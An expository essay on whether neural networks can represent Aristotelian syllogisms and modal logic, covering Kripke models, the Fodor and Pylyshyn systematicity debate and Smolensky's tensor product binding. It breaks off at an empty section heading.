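# Neural networks, modal logic and Aristotelian syllogisms

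## What does it mean for a neural network to represent a syllogism or a modal formula?

Neural networks are computing systems in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts connected the two subjects in 1943 by proving that small networks of idealised neurons can perform logical calculations. Two richer parts of logic have since become test cases for networks. One is the categorical syllogism, a two-premise form of argument that Aristotle analysed in his *Prior Analytics* in the fourth century BC. The other is modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly".

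The tests bear on a long dispute about the mind. Connectionism is the view that networks of simple connected units, whose connection strengths come from learning, can model thinking. The rival classical view is that the mind stores structured symbols, much as a computer stores text, and applies rules to them based on their form. Logical inference seems to suit the classical view, since a valid argument is valid because of its form. What would a network have to do to count as making such an inference?

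### Units, weights and training

A unit holds one number, its activation. Each connection between units has a weight, a positive or negative number that determines how strongly the sender affects the receiver. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit usually computes its activation by multiplying each sender's activation by the weight on its connection, adding the products, and applying an activation function to the total. The simplest activation function is a step, which returns 1 if the total exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise.

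A neural network can compute "and" with three units. Two input units stand for two statements, with activation 1 for true and 0 for false. Both connect with weights of 1 to an output unit whose threshold is 1.5. If both statements are true, the total input is 2 and the output unit turns on. Otherwise the total is at most 1 and the unit stays off. With a threshold of 0.5, the same network computes "or".

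No choice of weights and threshold makes these three units compute "exactly one of the two". Each weight alone would have to exceed the threshold, while their sum would have to stay at or below it. The threshold can't be negative, because the output must stay off when both inputs are 0. But if two numbers each exceed a non-negative threshold, their sum does too. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert emphasized this limitation in 1969. Adding a hidden layer, a row of units between input and output, solves the problem. One hidden unit computes "or", another computes "and", and the output unit gives the "or" a weight of 1 and the "and" a weight of −1, with a threshold of 0.5.

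Large networks learn their weights from examples instead of having them set by hand. The delta rule, an early training method, illustrates how. It changes each weight by the desired output minus the actual output, multiplied by the sending unit's activation and a small learning rate. If the "and" network starts with both weights at 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5, then with both inputs on, the total is 0.4 and the output is wrongly 0, so each weight rises by 0.5 to 0.7. The total is now 1.4, still too low, so each weight rises to 1.2. The total is then 2.4 and the output is correct. A single active input gives only 1.2, which correctly leaves the unit off.

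Frank Rosenblatt proved that this procedure always finds suitable weights eventually, if they exist. Networks with hidden layers need a more elaborate rule, backpropagation, which works out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error and corrects the weights layer by layer. Backpropagation is not guaranteed to find suitable weights, even if they exist. When training goes well, the network also gives the right output for inputs outside its training set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a network that learns to sort faces by sex and then sorts new photographs correctly.

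### The categorical syllogism

Each sentence in a categorical syllogism relates two terms in one of four forms: "all S are P" (A), "no S are P" (E), "some S are P" (I) and "some S are not P" (O), where "some" means at least one. The two premises share a middle term, M, which does not appear in the conclusion. The premises can arrange M and the conclusion's subject, S, and predicate, P, in four ways, called figures.

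| | Figure 1 | Figure 2 | Figure 3 | Figure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | M–P | P–M | M–P | P–M |
| Second premise | S–M | S–M | M–S | M–S |

The most famous valid syllogism is in figure 1. All humans are mortal; all Greeks are humans; therefore all Greeks are mortal. Medieval students called it Barbara, a name whose three a's stand for its three sentences of form A. It is valid because the set of Greeks lies inside the set of humans, which lies inside the set of mortals, so every Greek is mortal. The argument is still valid if its terms are replaced with nonsense words such as "wugs" and "blickets", which is what logicians mean when they call an argument valid by its form.

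Sixteen combinations of premise types and four figures give 64 premise pairs, the set that *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) and most other experiments use. Each pair can take a conclusion of any of the four types, which makes 256 syllogisms. Zhai (2015), in *Toward Probabilistic Natural Logic for Syllogistic Reasoning*, counts 24 of these as valid on the traditional reading and 15 as valid in modern predicate logic. The other nine are valid only if some term is not empty, which Aristotle assumed throughout. On that assumption, "all chimeras are monsters" implies "some monsters are chimeras". In modern logic the inference fails, because the first statement is true and the second false when there are no chimeras.

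The premises "No artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists" do not imply that no artists are chemists, though most people think they do. Suppose a room contains only Ann, who is an artist and a chemist, and Bob, who is a baker and a chemist. Both premises are true of the room, but the conclusion is false because of Ann. The premises do imply that some chemists are not artists, since any baker, like Bob, is a chemist who is not an artist. This answer makes up only 3% of the responses in the data from 139 people that Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) use in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. It depends on there being at least one baker, so it is one of the nine conclusions that modern logic rejects, and a strict modern logician would say that nothing follows.

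An experiment's answer key therefore depends on a convention. Eisape and colleagues take the traditional view that terms are non-empty, and they accept conclusions with either term as the subject (artists or chemists). Under these rules, 27 of the 64 premise pairs have a valid conclusion. Without the assumption that terms are non-empty, only 22 do.

To show that a pair of premises yields no conclusion, Aristotle looked for two sets of terms that keep the premises true but together rule out every possible conclusion. For example, "all flowers need water" and "all roses need water" don't establish that all roses are flowers, even though they are. If we replace "roses" with "cats", the premises stay true but no cats are flowers, so the premises can't establish that all or some of the things in question are flowers. All roses are flowers, so the premises can't establish that none of them are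 or that some are not. These are the only four forms a conclusion can take. People go wrong here because an argument seems more valid when its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call the content effect.

### Necessity, possibility and possible worlds

Modal logic adds the operators □ ("necessarily") and ◇ ("possibly") to ordinary logic. Truth tables can't define them, because a statement's truth does not determine whether it is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* points out that "dogs are dogs" and "dogs are pets" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true. The standard solution is the Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke. It consists of a set of possible worlds, an accessibility relation that specifies which worlds count as possible from each world, and a list of the basic statements that are true at each world. A world "sees"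 the worlds accessible from it. □p is true at a world if p is true at every world it sees, and ◇p is true at a world if p is true at one or more of them.

For example, a model might have three worlds, with p true at w1 and w2 and false at w3. Only w2 is accessible from w1, only w3 is accessible from w2, and no world is accessible from w3. At w1 both □p and ◇p are true, because p is true at w2. At w2 both are false, because p is false at w3. At w3 □p is true even though p is false there, because w3 has no accessible worlds and so p is trivially true at all of them.

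That is a poor account of necessity, since whatever is necessary ought to be the case. The cure is a frame condition, a requirement on the accessibility relation. Require every world to see itself (reflexivity) and w3 now sees w3, where p is false, so □p is false there too. The inference from □p to p now holds in every model that meets the requirement, and the resulting logic is T. (The encyclopedia calls it M.)

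In the reflexive version of the example, w1 sees itself and w2. Since p is true at both, □p is true at w1. But w2 sees w3, where p is false, so □p is false at w2 and □□p is false at w1. In T, then, "necessarily p" does not entail "necessarily necessarily p". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Modal Logic* makes the same point using possibility, with a statement that is possibly possible but not possible. In our example, "not p" is such a statement at w1, because reaching a world where it is true takes two steps.

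If accessibility is transitive, a world can access every world that is accessible from the worlds it can access. World w1 can then access w3, so □p becomes false at w1 and the counterexample disappears. The same holds in every transitive model, because any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one, so □p already covers every world that □□p covers. Reflexivity and transitivity together give the logic S4.

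The inference from ◇p to □◇p still fails in this model. At w1, ◇p is true. But w3 sees only itself, so ◇p is false at w3 and □◇p is false at w1. If we add symmetry, meaning that whenever one world sees another, the other sees it back, then all three worlds see one another. Both ◇p and □◇p are then true everywhere. Logicians call the resulting logic S5.

Which modal logic is correct depends on what □ means. If □ means "it will always be the case that", accessibility is the earlier-than relation, which is transitive but not reflexive. If □ means "it ought to be the case that", □p does not entail p. Whether □p entails □□p therefore depends on the logic, and a test question that asks this without specifying the logic has no right answer.

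Model checking means working out whether a formula is true in one given model. This can be done mechanically by marking each part of the formula, smallest first, as true or false at every world. An argument is valid if, in every model of the relevant kind, the conclusion is true wherever the premises are. One counterexample refutes validity, but checking any number of models without finding one does not establish it. Adding the arrow from w1 to w3 removed the counterexample above, but this did not establish validity in S4. The proof was that any world reachable in two steps in an S4 model is also reachable in one. Deciding validity also generally takes far more computation than model checking, which limits what a given network design can do.

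The same distinction applies to syllogisms. Checking whether every baker in a particular room is a chemist is model checking, while the validity of Barbara means that its conclusion is true in every possible room where its premises are true.

### Syllogisms as modal formulas

Under the definitions above, □ behaves like "all" and ◇ like "some", so modal notation can express syllogisms. In this translation, each thing is a world, every world sees every world including itself, and the statement A is true at a world when that thing is an A. The middle column below follows the German study *Eine vollstaendige Formalisierung der Aristotelischen Notwendigkeitssyllogistik*; ∀x means "for every x", ∃x "for at least one x", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not".

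| Sentence | Predicate logic | Modal form |
|---|---|---|
| All A are B | ∀x(Ax → Bx) | □(A → B) |
| No A are B | ∀x(Ax → ¬Bx) | □(A → ¬B) |
| Some A are B | ∃x(Ax ∧ Bx) | ◇(A ∧ B) |
| Some A are not B | ∃x(Ax ∧ ¬Bx) | ◇(A ∧ ¬B) |

Barbara becomes the inference from □(M → P) and □(S → M) to □(S → P). At any world, if S is true then M is true, and if M is true then P is true, so S → P holds at every world.

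The room with Ann and Bob is a Kripke model whose two worlds are the two people. "No artists are chemists" is □(artist → ¬chemist), which is false because artist → ¬chemist is false at Ann. The correct conclusion, ◇(chemist ∧ ¬artist), follows only with the extra premise ◇baker, which expresses the old assumption that terms are non-empty.

This is the simplest part of modal logic. Every world is accessible from every world, so the accessibility relation can be ignored, and no syllogism needs one box inside another. A network that handled syllogisms perfectly might still fail on □□p in T, where the formula's truth depends on which worlds are accessible from which. Modal logic can also be expressed in syllogistic terms. *On the satisfiability problem for a 3-level quantified syllogistic* (2013) formalises S5 inside a "quantified syllogistic", a formal language about sets.

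In the translation □ means only "for every thing". Aristotle wanted more than that. He also studied syllogisms whose premises contain the word "necessarily", and his verdicts on them have puzzled readers almost from his own time. Uckelman and Johnston, in *A Simple Semantics for Aristotelian Apodeictic Syllogistics*, set out the best-known puzzle, the problem of the two Barbaras. Aristotle accepts this argument:

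- All B are necessarily A; all C are B; so all C are necessarily A.

He rejects this one:

- All B are A; all C are necessarily B; so all C are necessarily A.

His associate Theophrastus rejected both, on the principle that a conclusion is never stronger than the weakest premise. The twentieth-century logician Jan Łukasiewicz accepted both. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended Aristotle with an example. If all elms are necessarily deciduous, and all the trees in my yard are elms, then all the trees in my yard are necessarily deciduous, even though I could have planted something else. An argument of the kind Aristotle rejected is that all elms are diseased and wych elms are necessarily elms, so wych elms are necessarily diseased. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the elms are diseased only by accident.

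The results depend heavily on where the box goes. If we write "all B are necessarily A" as ∀x(Bx → □Ax), with the necessity attached to each thing, ordinary modal logic gives exactly Aristotle's two verdicts. But this reading breaks his rule that "necessarily no B is A" implies "necessarily no A is B". For example, if the only white things are swans, each white thing is necessarily not a raven, yet a raven could have been white. Uckelman and Johnston instead put the box in front of the whole sentence and use S5 models. They also change the definition of validity, discarding every world where the premise about the particular case is false before testing the conclusion. Once the worlds where the yard holds a pine are discarded, the trees in the yard are deciduous in every remaining world. This definition reproduces all of Aristotle's verdicts for premises with and without "necessarily", but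 it fails for syllogisms with "possibly".

### Four questions about one inference

Suppose a network has twelve input units, four for the form of the first premise, four for the form of the second, and four for the figure. It has 64 hidden units, one for each premise pair. Each is an "and" unit with a threshold of 2.5 that turns on when its own three inputs are on. Eight output units represent the possible conclusions (four forms, with the two end terms in either order), and a ninth represents "nothing follows". Each output unit is an "or" over the hidden units for the premise pairs that have that answer. The network gets all 64 pairs right. Does it reason syllogistically?

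In one sense, a neural network can clearly represent a syllogism or a modal formula, because some set of weights encodes it. Proofs about what a network can do usually show that such weights exist.

A network that can represent an inference may not be able to learn it from examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there were often weights that would do a job but that early learning rules had no way to find. Backpropagation can find such weights in more cases, but not all.

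The 64-unit network generalises badly. If its hidden units are fixed and its output weights are trained on 54 of the premise pairs, it learns nothing about the other ten, because each pair has its own hidden unit. The network also skips a job that any reader of English has to do, since someone sorted the sentences into forms before it received them. Given "all bakers are artists, and some bakers are chemists", a reader must assign "bakers" to the role of middle term, and must assign "humans" to that role in the next syllogism. Cognitive scientists call this variable binding. A system that infers by form should be able to do it with any words, including words outside its training set, whether or not the conclusion is believable.

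The network's design doesn't explain why people who can make one of these inferences can usually make others of the same structure. Rewiring one output connection of the 64-unit network makes it answer "nothing follows" to Barbara while it still handles the other 63 pairs perfectly, and the design allows both versions equally. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism on this point, the systematicity of thought, in 1988. Some connectionists would answer that a network can run a symbol processor, but then the symbols explain the systematicity. Radical connectionists reject symbols as an account of the mind, so they need another explanation.

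## Why did Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that connectionism cannot explain systematic inference?

In 1988, when neural networks were winning many converts in psychology, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They disputed how connectionists relate mental representations to one another, not whether brains are networks of neurons or whether minds contain representations. In connectionist models, they argued, the only basic relation between two representations is causal, with activity in one raising or lowering activity in the other. In classical models, one representation can also be part of another, as the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary".

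### Two machines that infer A from "A and B"

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the difference between connectionist and classical machines with two simple examples. The connectionist network has a node labelled "A&B" (where & means "and") connected to nodes labelled "A" and "B", so turning on the "A&B" node turns on the other two. The classical machine writes strings of symbols on a tape and follows one rule, which is to write P whenever a string of the form P&Q appears.

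A connectionist network and a Turing machine can both infer A from A&B. In the network, relabelling the nodes would not change how activation flows, and no part of the "A&B" node stands for A. The string on the Turing machine's tape contains an A, and the machine's rule works by finding it. The same rule therefore handles C&D, or (A or B or C)&(D or E or F), while the network needs new nodes and connections for each.

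Fodor and Pylyshyn add that it makes no difference if a node is really a pattern of activity over many units. Such a pattern has pieces, but a piece counts as a part in their sense only if it has its own meaning. Critics later attacked this step.

One possible repair is to use units that each stand for a word in a role, such as "John as lover" and "Mary as loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then activate the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Units for larger combinations, such as "John as lover of Mary", would remove the confusion, but the network would need about as many of them as there are sentences.

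This is the problem of variable binding, and it affects syllogisms too. Suppose a network has units for "bakers as subject", "bakers as predicate" and so on, plus units for "all" and "some". These two pairs of premises turn on exactly the same units:

- All bakers are artists; some chemists are bakers.
- All chemists are bakers; some bakers are artists.

From the top pair it follows that some chemists are artists. From the bottom pair nothing follows about chemists and artists.

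### Minds without gaps

Fodor and Pylyshyn then point out that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might know how to say one and not the other, but no native speaker knows how to say only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn also predict that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

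They argue that inference is systematic in the same way. Any mind that infers P from P&Q&R also infers P from P&Q. Likewise, anyone who infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went" also infers it from "John, Mary and Susan went". The classical explanation is that all these premises are strings of statements joined by "and", and that a single operation can detach a statement from any such string.

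A network can also infer P from both P&Q&R and P&Q if its builder connects each of those nodes to the P node. But the two nodes have nothing in common, so the builder could connect one without the other. It would be just as easy to build a network that simplifies conjunctions with three or five members but not those with two, four or six, or one that simplifies only the premises it acquired on Tuesdays. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that if the mind had no symbols with parts, we should expect gaps like these everywhere, and we find none.

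Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipate the reply that a connectionist could simply add a separate assumption that every network in nature that can represent one of two related thoughts can also represent the other. They answer that the connectionist would then have to explain how nature produces only such networks. They say that the only mechanism known to do this is a classical architecture.

### Why networks that run symbol systems don't help

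Networks can still do logic, because threshold units can compute "and", "or" and "not", which are enough to build a computer's circuits. A large enough network can therefore compute whatever a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer) can, up to the limits of the network's memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant this, and quote the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland saying the same.

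Fodor and Pylyshyn think the fact that the brain is a network of neurons doesn't help connectionism, because a system can have different structures at different levels. The VAX, a computer of the time, was physically made of elements that passed electrical activity to one another and changed state at a threshold. But to explain why it gave a certain answer, one would describe its symbols and its program. If neurons implement a symbol system in the same way, the symbols explain why thought is systematic, and the network explains only how the brain builds symbols. An account of the network would be worth having, but it would no more compete with classical psychology than the theory of molecules competes with geology.

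Fodor and Pylyshyn leave connectionists four options. They can insist that mental representations have no parts, and leave systematicity unexplained. They can accept representations with parts but keep association as the only mental process, which Fodor and Pylyshyn compare to "having the can but not the opener", because association does not respond to parts. They can present networks as a theory of how the brain implements symbols. Or they can claim only that networks carry out some mental processes, probably statistical inference.

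As applied to inference, the argument comes to this:

1. Human inference is systematic: whoever can make one inference of a given form can make others of that form.
2. A theory of the mind's architecture must explain why this is so, and not merely allow it.
3. Classical architecture explains it.
4. Networks whose representations have no parts do not explain it.
5. Networks whose representations do have parts, and whose processes respond to those parts, implement a classical architecture.
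6. So connectionism either fails to explain systematic inference or offers no alternative to the classical view.

Few critics deny that networks of partless nodes leave systematicity unexplained. They have attacked everything else.

### Does the argument rule out the brain?

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that the argument proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that a small network with one node per concept cannot build complex meanings out of simpler ones, then say that the same holds if each concept is a pattern over many units. Every network represents concepts in one of these two ways, so the argument covers every network, including networks that run a Turing machine, which by common consent can build complex meanings. Since the brain resembles a network in many ways, the argument may also imply that the brain cannot build them.

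Fodor and Pylyshyn did not mean their argument to cover networks that run symbol systems, but Chalmers finds nothing in their reasoning that excludes such networks. He compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who claims to have proved that life cannot arise on any planet and, when someone mentions Earth, replies that she has proved it for all the others. She needs to say which step of the proof fails for Earth, and that step may fail for Mars too. Likewise, the step that fails for networks running symbol systems may fail for other networks.

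Chalmers doubts that the argument extends from single nodes to patterns of activity. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, each concept has one fixed node, so "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" activate the same nodes. In a network that runs a Turing machine, a concept can appear in different places at different times, as a word can appear anywhere on a page. Patterns over many units can also change with a concept's role in networks that don't run a Turing machine. Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which bind a concept to its role by multiplying their vectors, are one example.

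The argument avoids the objection if its target is read as any system, network or not, whose symbols lack literal parts. A network that runs a Turing machine has symbols with literal parts, so it is exempt. The five premises above follow this reading. So does McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, who states the challenge as a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or implements a "language of thought". Chalmers replies that this version assumes what it should prove, that only symbols with literal parts can explain systematicity. Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, similarly finds that their case for the incompatibility of the classical and connectionist views begs the question.

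The dilemma therefore survives Chalmers's refutation, but it now rests heavily on premise 5, the claim that any network with usable structure is really a classical system. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition makes that claim hard to defend. They require a classical symbol to contain its parts physically, and those parts to cause what happens next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar test by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, in which producing a sentence-like representation must also produce its parts, as writing "John loves Mary" includes writing "Mary". A network can encode a sentence as a pattern from which its parts can be recovered, even though no piece of the pattern is a copy of any part. Such a network has structured representations but fails the test for being classical. This does not yet show that the network would explain systematicity.

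Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had already objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assume that connectionists do without structured representations, when connectionists had often tried to build them. Chater and Oaksford agree that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but they deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so a mental process that lasts less than a second has time for only about 100 steps in a row. This limit rules out some theories about the mind's symbols, such as the theory that people add two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from one number and adding it to the other. Adding a million to a million that way would take a million steps, but most people can do it in under a second.

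Fodor and Pylyshyn had answered that the 100-step limit excludes only the absurd idea that brains run symbols just as electronic computers do, and that symbolic steps can also run in parallel. This is a fair reply to the claim that the limit refutes all classical theories, but it doesn't answer Chater and Oaksford's example, where they use the limit to reject one particular theory. Chater and Oaksford's point makes implementation a more respectable job for connectionism, but it doesn't give connectionists a rival explanation of systematicity.

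### Classical systems can have gaps too

A classical machine could have the rule "if a string contains exactly two &-signs, write whatever comes before the leftmost one". It would infer P from P&Q&R but not from P&Q, a gap that no mind is supposed to have. It would still meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a classical machine, because its symbols have parts and its rule responds to them. Kenneth Aizawa, Robert Matthews and Robert Hadley all made this kind of objection in 1997. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of their point, a classical model can recognise "John loves Mary" without recognising "Mary loves John", depending on its rules.

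Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer that a classical theory would have to "go out of its way" to produce such a gap, while a theory of nodes without parts can allow one without any extra assumption. This answer has some force, since a rule that works for every conjunction is simpler than one that works only for conjunctions with three members. But the definition of a classical architecture doesn't imply that minds acquire simple rules. That is a further assumption about learning or evolution, and a connectionist could make a similar one, for example that training tends to produce weights that treat inferences of the same form alike.

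In a 1990 reply to Smolensky, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin set a higher standard. They argued that it is a law of nature that anyone who can think aRb (say, that John loves Mary) can also think bRa (that Mary loves John). A theory therefore has to explain why this must be so, a requirement philosophers call nomic necessity. They granted that Smolensky might wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa, but he could equally wire one to represent aRb if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. They claimed that in the classical picture the link between aRb and bRa is built in, because anyone who can represent aRb already has a, R and b.

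Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, replies that a system with the three symbols can't put them in a different order unless it also has algorithms that build and interpret combinations, which classical theorists take for granted. Smolensky had gone further and accused them of getting systematicity purely by stipulation. Hadley thinks this is unfair, because work on computer processing of language offers many examples of suitable algorithms. But he argues that if classical theorists may assume general algorithms, connectionists may assume general processing mechanisms made of weights, activation functions and thresholds. Either might have evolved. So in one sense neither architecture makes systematicity necessary, and in the sense in which classical architecture does, some connectionist architectures do too.

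Hadley's reply seems right about the strict standard. Fodor and McLaughlin could retreat to a weaker standard that classical systems meet and networks cannot, but according to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet made a convincing case for one. That leaves premise 3 as a claim about which theory explains systematicity better. Antony rejects the inference from that claim to the truth of the classical view, but agrees that Fodor and Pylyshyn gave connectionists an important empirical challenge. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that the 1988 argument fails, but that its conclusion survives the networks that critics offered as counterexamples.

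### Is human inference systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn support their claims about inference with examples, not experiments. Van Gelder and Niklasson (1994), in *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture*, reviewed the experimental literature and found results that did not fit these claims. They looked at modus tollens, the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". If people make this inference by applying a rule to its form, they should do equally well whatever A and B are.

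In a 1983 study of psychologists, biologists and physicists, only 41% recognised that modus tollens is valid when the question used letters. When it used concrete statements, such as "if Rex is a terrier, then he likes apples", 69% of another group did. For modus ponens, the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", the figures were 89% and 100%. Van Gelder and Niklasson infer that about 30% of people do not treat inferences of identical form identically, though this assumes that the two groups were comparable.

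They also cite the psychologist Peter Wason's card task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are A, D, 3 and 7. Participants say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Choosing the 7 corresponds to modus tollens, and people rarely do it. They often do much better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking beer.

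People's reasoning abilities do come in clusters, van Gelder and Niklasson conclude, but not in the clusters that classical architecture predicts.

People's performance on syllogisms is uneven too. Most people find Barbara easy, but very few conclude from "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists" that some chemists are not artists, although that inference is also valid if there are bakers.

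Fodor and Pylyshyn have a partial answer to this. They claim only that a mind that can make one inference can, "pretty generally", make similar ones, and in a footnote they exempt inferences of the same logical type that differ in complexity, for example because one has longer premises. It would not surprise them if a mind could infer A from "A or B" and "not B", but failed when it had to eliminate four of five alternatives. That is why the minds they describe as impossible can make a longer inference but not a shorter one.

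The two syllogisms have premises of about the same length, so length can't explain the difference, but the number of steps might. Barbara takes one step, while the harder syllogism takes three: converting "no artists are bakers" into "no bakers are artists", using the existence of bakers to get "some chemists are bakers", and combining the two results. Arguably the two syllogisms aren't of the same logical type, in which case the claim about similar inferences doesn't apply to them. Exempting them is reasonable as long as complexity is measured independently of how people perform, for example by the number of steps. If an inference counted as complex simply because people fail at it, no experiment could count against systematicity.

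The exemption for complexity can't cover the content effect. People are tempted to accept the invalid argument about roses and flowers but not its counterpart about cats, though the two have the same form, length and number of steps.

A classical theorist has to say instead that people have the right rule but something else interferes with it. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that symbol manipulation is only one of many interacting causes of behaviour, and that classical models needn't portray people as supremely logical. Van Gelder and Niklasson reply that the 1988 argument was supposed not to rely on idealised abilities, because connectionists distrust them. They add that anyone who blames interference must explain how it produces the errors people make. Until someone does, they say, classical theorists can't claim systematic inference as a success.

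Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that the debate is misguided, because the claim of systematicity becomes either trivial or false once it is defined precisely. Modus tollens shows how this could happen. If "related" inferences are just the ones people in fact make together, it is trivial that related inferences go together. If they are all the inferences with the same form, the experiments suggest that the claim is false.

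McLaughlin defends the challenge against doubts of this kind, arguing that a clear account of systematicity shows that thought is systematic. Hadley reports that in 1993 McLaughlin defined a thinker as systematic when its architecture causally ensures that it can take an attitude towards aRb if and only if it can take the same attitude towards bRa. Hadley limits this definition to thinking and understanding, because someone who can believe that Kim sees a tree may be unable to believe that a tree sees Kim. He also cites evidence that very young children lack the stronger forms of systematicity.

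On this definition, systematicity concerns which thoughts a person can have, not which conclusions the person draws from them. Hadley observes that Fodor and McLaughlin focus almost entirely on thoughts when they argue for necessity. That part of the case is strong, because people who understand "all bakers are artists" do understand "all artists are bakers". The claim that matters for syllogisms, that people reason equally well with every premise of the same form, is much weaker.

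### What a successful reply would have to show

To answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, a connectionist has to show that a network's design and training lead it to make every inference of a given form if it makes any. Finding weights that produce all these inferences is not enough, because with other weights the same network would make only some of them. The connectionist's assumptions also have to be no more specific than those a classical theorist makes about rules.

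The inferences must include new cases. Hadley calls a network strongly systematic only if it can handle a word in a position that the word never occupied in training. For example, a network trained on syllogisms that use "bakers" only as an end term should also handle syllogisms in which "bakers" is the middle term.

The network must also do this without containing symbols whose literal parts drive the process. Otherwise, Fodor and Pylyshyn can fairly call it an implementation of the classical view. If it is meant to model human reasoning, it should also make human errors, including those due to the content effect.

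## How did connectionists build networks that handle structured premises?

For network builders, Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection is essentially about variable binding, which means keeping each word attached to its role until the network has drawn its conclusion. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, illustrate this with the rule that if x gives z to y, then y owns z. Someone who hears that John gave Mary a book must substitute Mary for y both times. Substituting John the second time would lead to the conclusion that John still owns the book. The syllogism Barbara also requires variable binding, because each of its three terms appears twice.

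The simplest solution gives every position its own group of units, like the boxes on a form. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time through seven groups of input units. The drawback is that what such a network learns about a letter in one box doesn't carry over to the same letter in another box, because the boxes share no input units or weights. Connectionists tried several ways round this. (John Barnden's Conposit, a syllogism model, used the relative positions of symbols in a grid.)

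### Multiplying words by their roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, represented positions, as well as words, as patterns of activation over many units. Each word, or filler, has a vector (a list of activations), and so does each position, or role. To bind a word to a role, the method multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector and stores the products in a set of binding units. The result is the tensor product of the two vectors. The code for a whole sentence is the sum of its bindings.

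Suppose that "bakers" is (1, 2), "artists" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the predicate role is (1, −1). Two numbers times two numbers makes four binding units. (The example omits "all", which would be a third filler with a role of its own.)

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers as subject | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Artists as predicate | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **All bakers are artists** | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
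| Artists as subject | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bakers as predicate | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **All artists are bakers** | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two sentences get different codes. If we had just added the word vectors, both would have come out as (4, 3).

Adding units 1 and 2 and halving the result, then doing the same with units 3 and 4, gives (1, 2), which is "bakers", the subject of the first sentence. Subtracting instead of adding gives the predicate, (3, 1), or "artists". Recovery is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

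The same arithmetic can copy the outer terms of Barbara into a conclusion. Suppose one set of four units holds "all bakers are artists", which is (4, −2, 3, 1), and another holds "all chemists are bakers". If "chemists" is (0, 2), the second premise is (1, −1, 4, 0). The conclusion combines the subject of the second premise with the predicate of the first. The first output unit adds half the sum of units 1 and 2 in the second premise, which is 0, to half the difference between units 1 and 2 in the first premise, which is 3. The second output unit subtracts the 3 instead of adding it. The other two output units do the same with units 3 and 4. The output is (3, −3, 3, 1), the code for "all chemists are artists".

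Every weight in this network is ½, −½ or 0. The weights depend only on the role vectors, so they work for any terms, whether "bakers", "chemists" or "wugs". This network is much closer to a rule than the one with 64 hidden units, which needed a separate unit for every premise pair.

But the copying network would also conclude that all chemists are artists from "all bakers are artists" and "all chemists are dentists". It has to check that the two middle terms match, and no weighted sum can do that, for the same reason that none can compute "exactly one of the two". Suppose the network assigns points to each possible subject of the first premise and, separately, to each possible predicate of the second, and accepts the pair if the total passes a threshold. It should accept bakers–bakers and artists–artists but reject bakers–artists and artists–bakers. Each word occurs once in each place either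 way, so the two matching pairs have the same combined total as the two mismatched pairs. If both matching pairs pass the threshold, at least one mismatched pair must pass too.

Multiplication lets a network check whether two premises share a middle term. Subtracting one middle term's vector from the other's, squaring the differences and adding them up gives 0 for bakers and bakers, and (1−3)² + (2−1)² = 5 for bakers and artists. Squaring a difference multiplies the activities of two units together, which a weighted sum does not do but Smolensky's binding units already do.

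With 100 filler units and 10 role units, the scheme needs 1,000 binding units, and each extra level of nesting multiplies that number again. Adding premises on the same units can also make different pairs of premises indistinguishable. Smolensky points out that the strings ax, bx, ay and by can't all have independent codes, because ax and by together contain the same bindings as ay and bx. Similarly, if the network adds "all bakers are artists" to "all chemists are dentists", it gets the same code as for "all bakers are dentists" plus "all chemists are artists". The Barbara example therefore keeps its premises apart. A further role vector for "first premise" or "second premise" would also keep them distinct.

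### Do the parts do any work?

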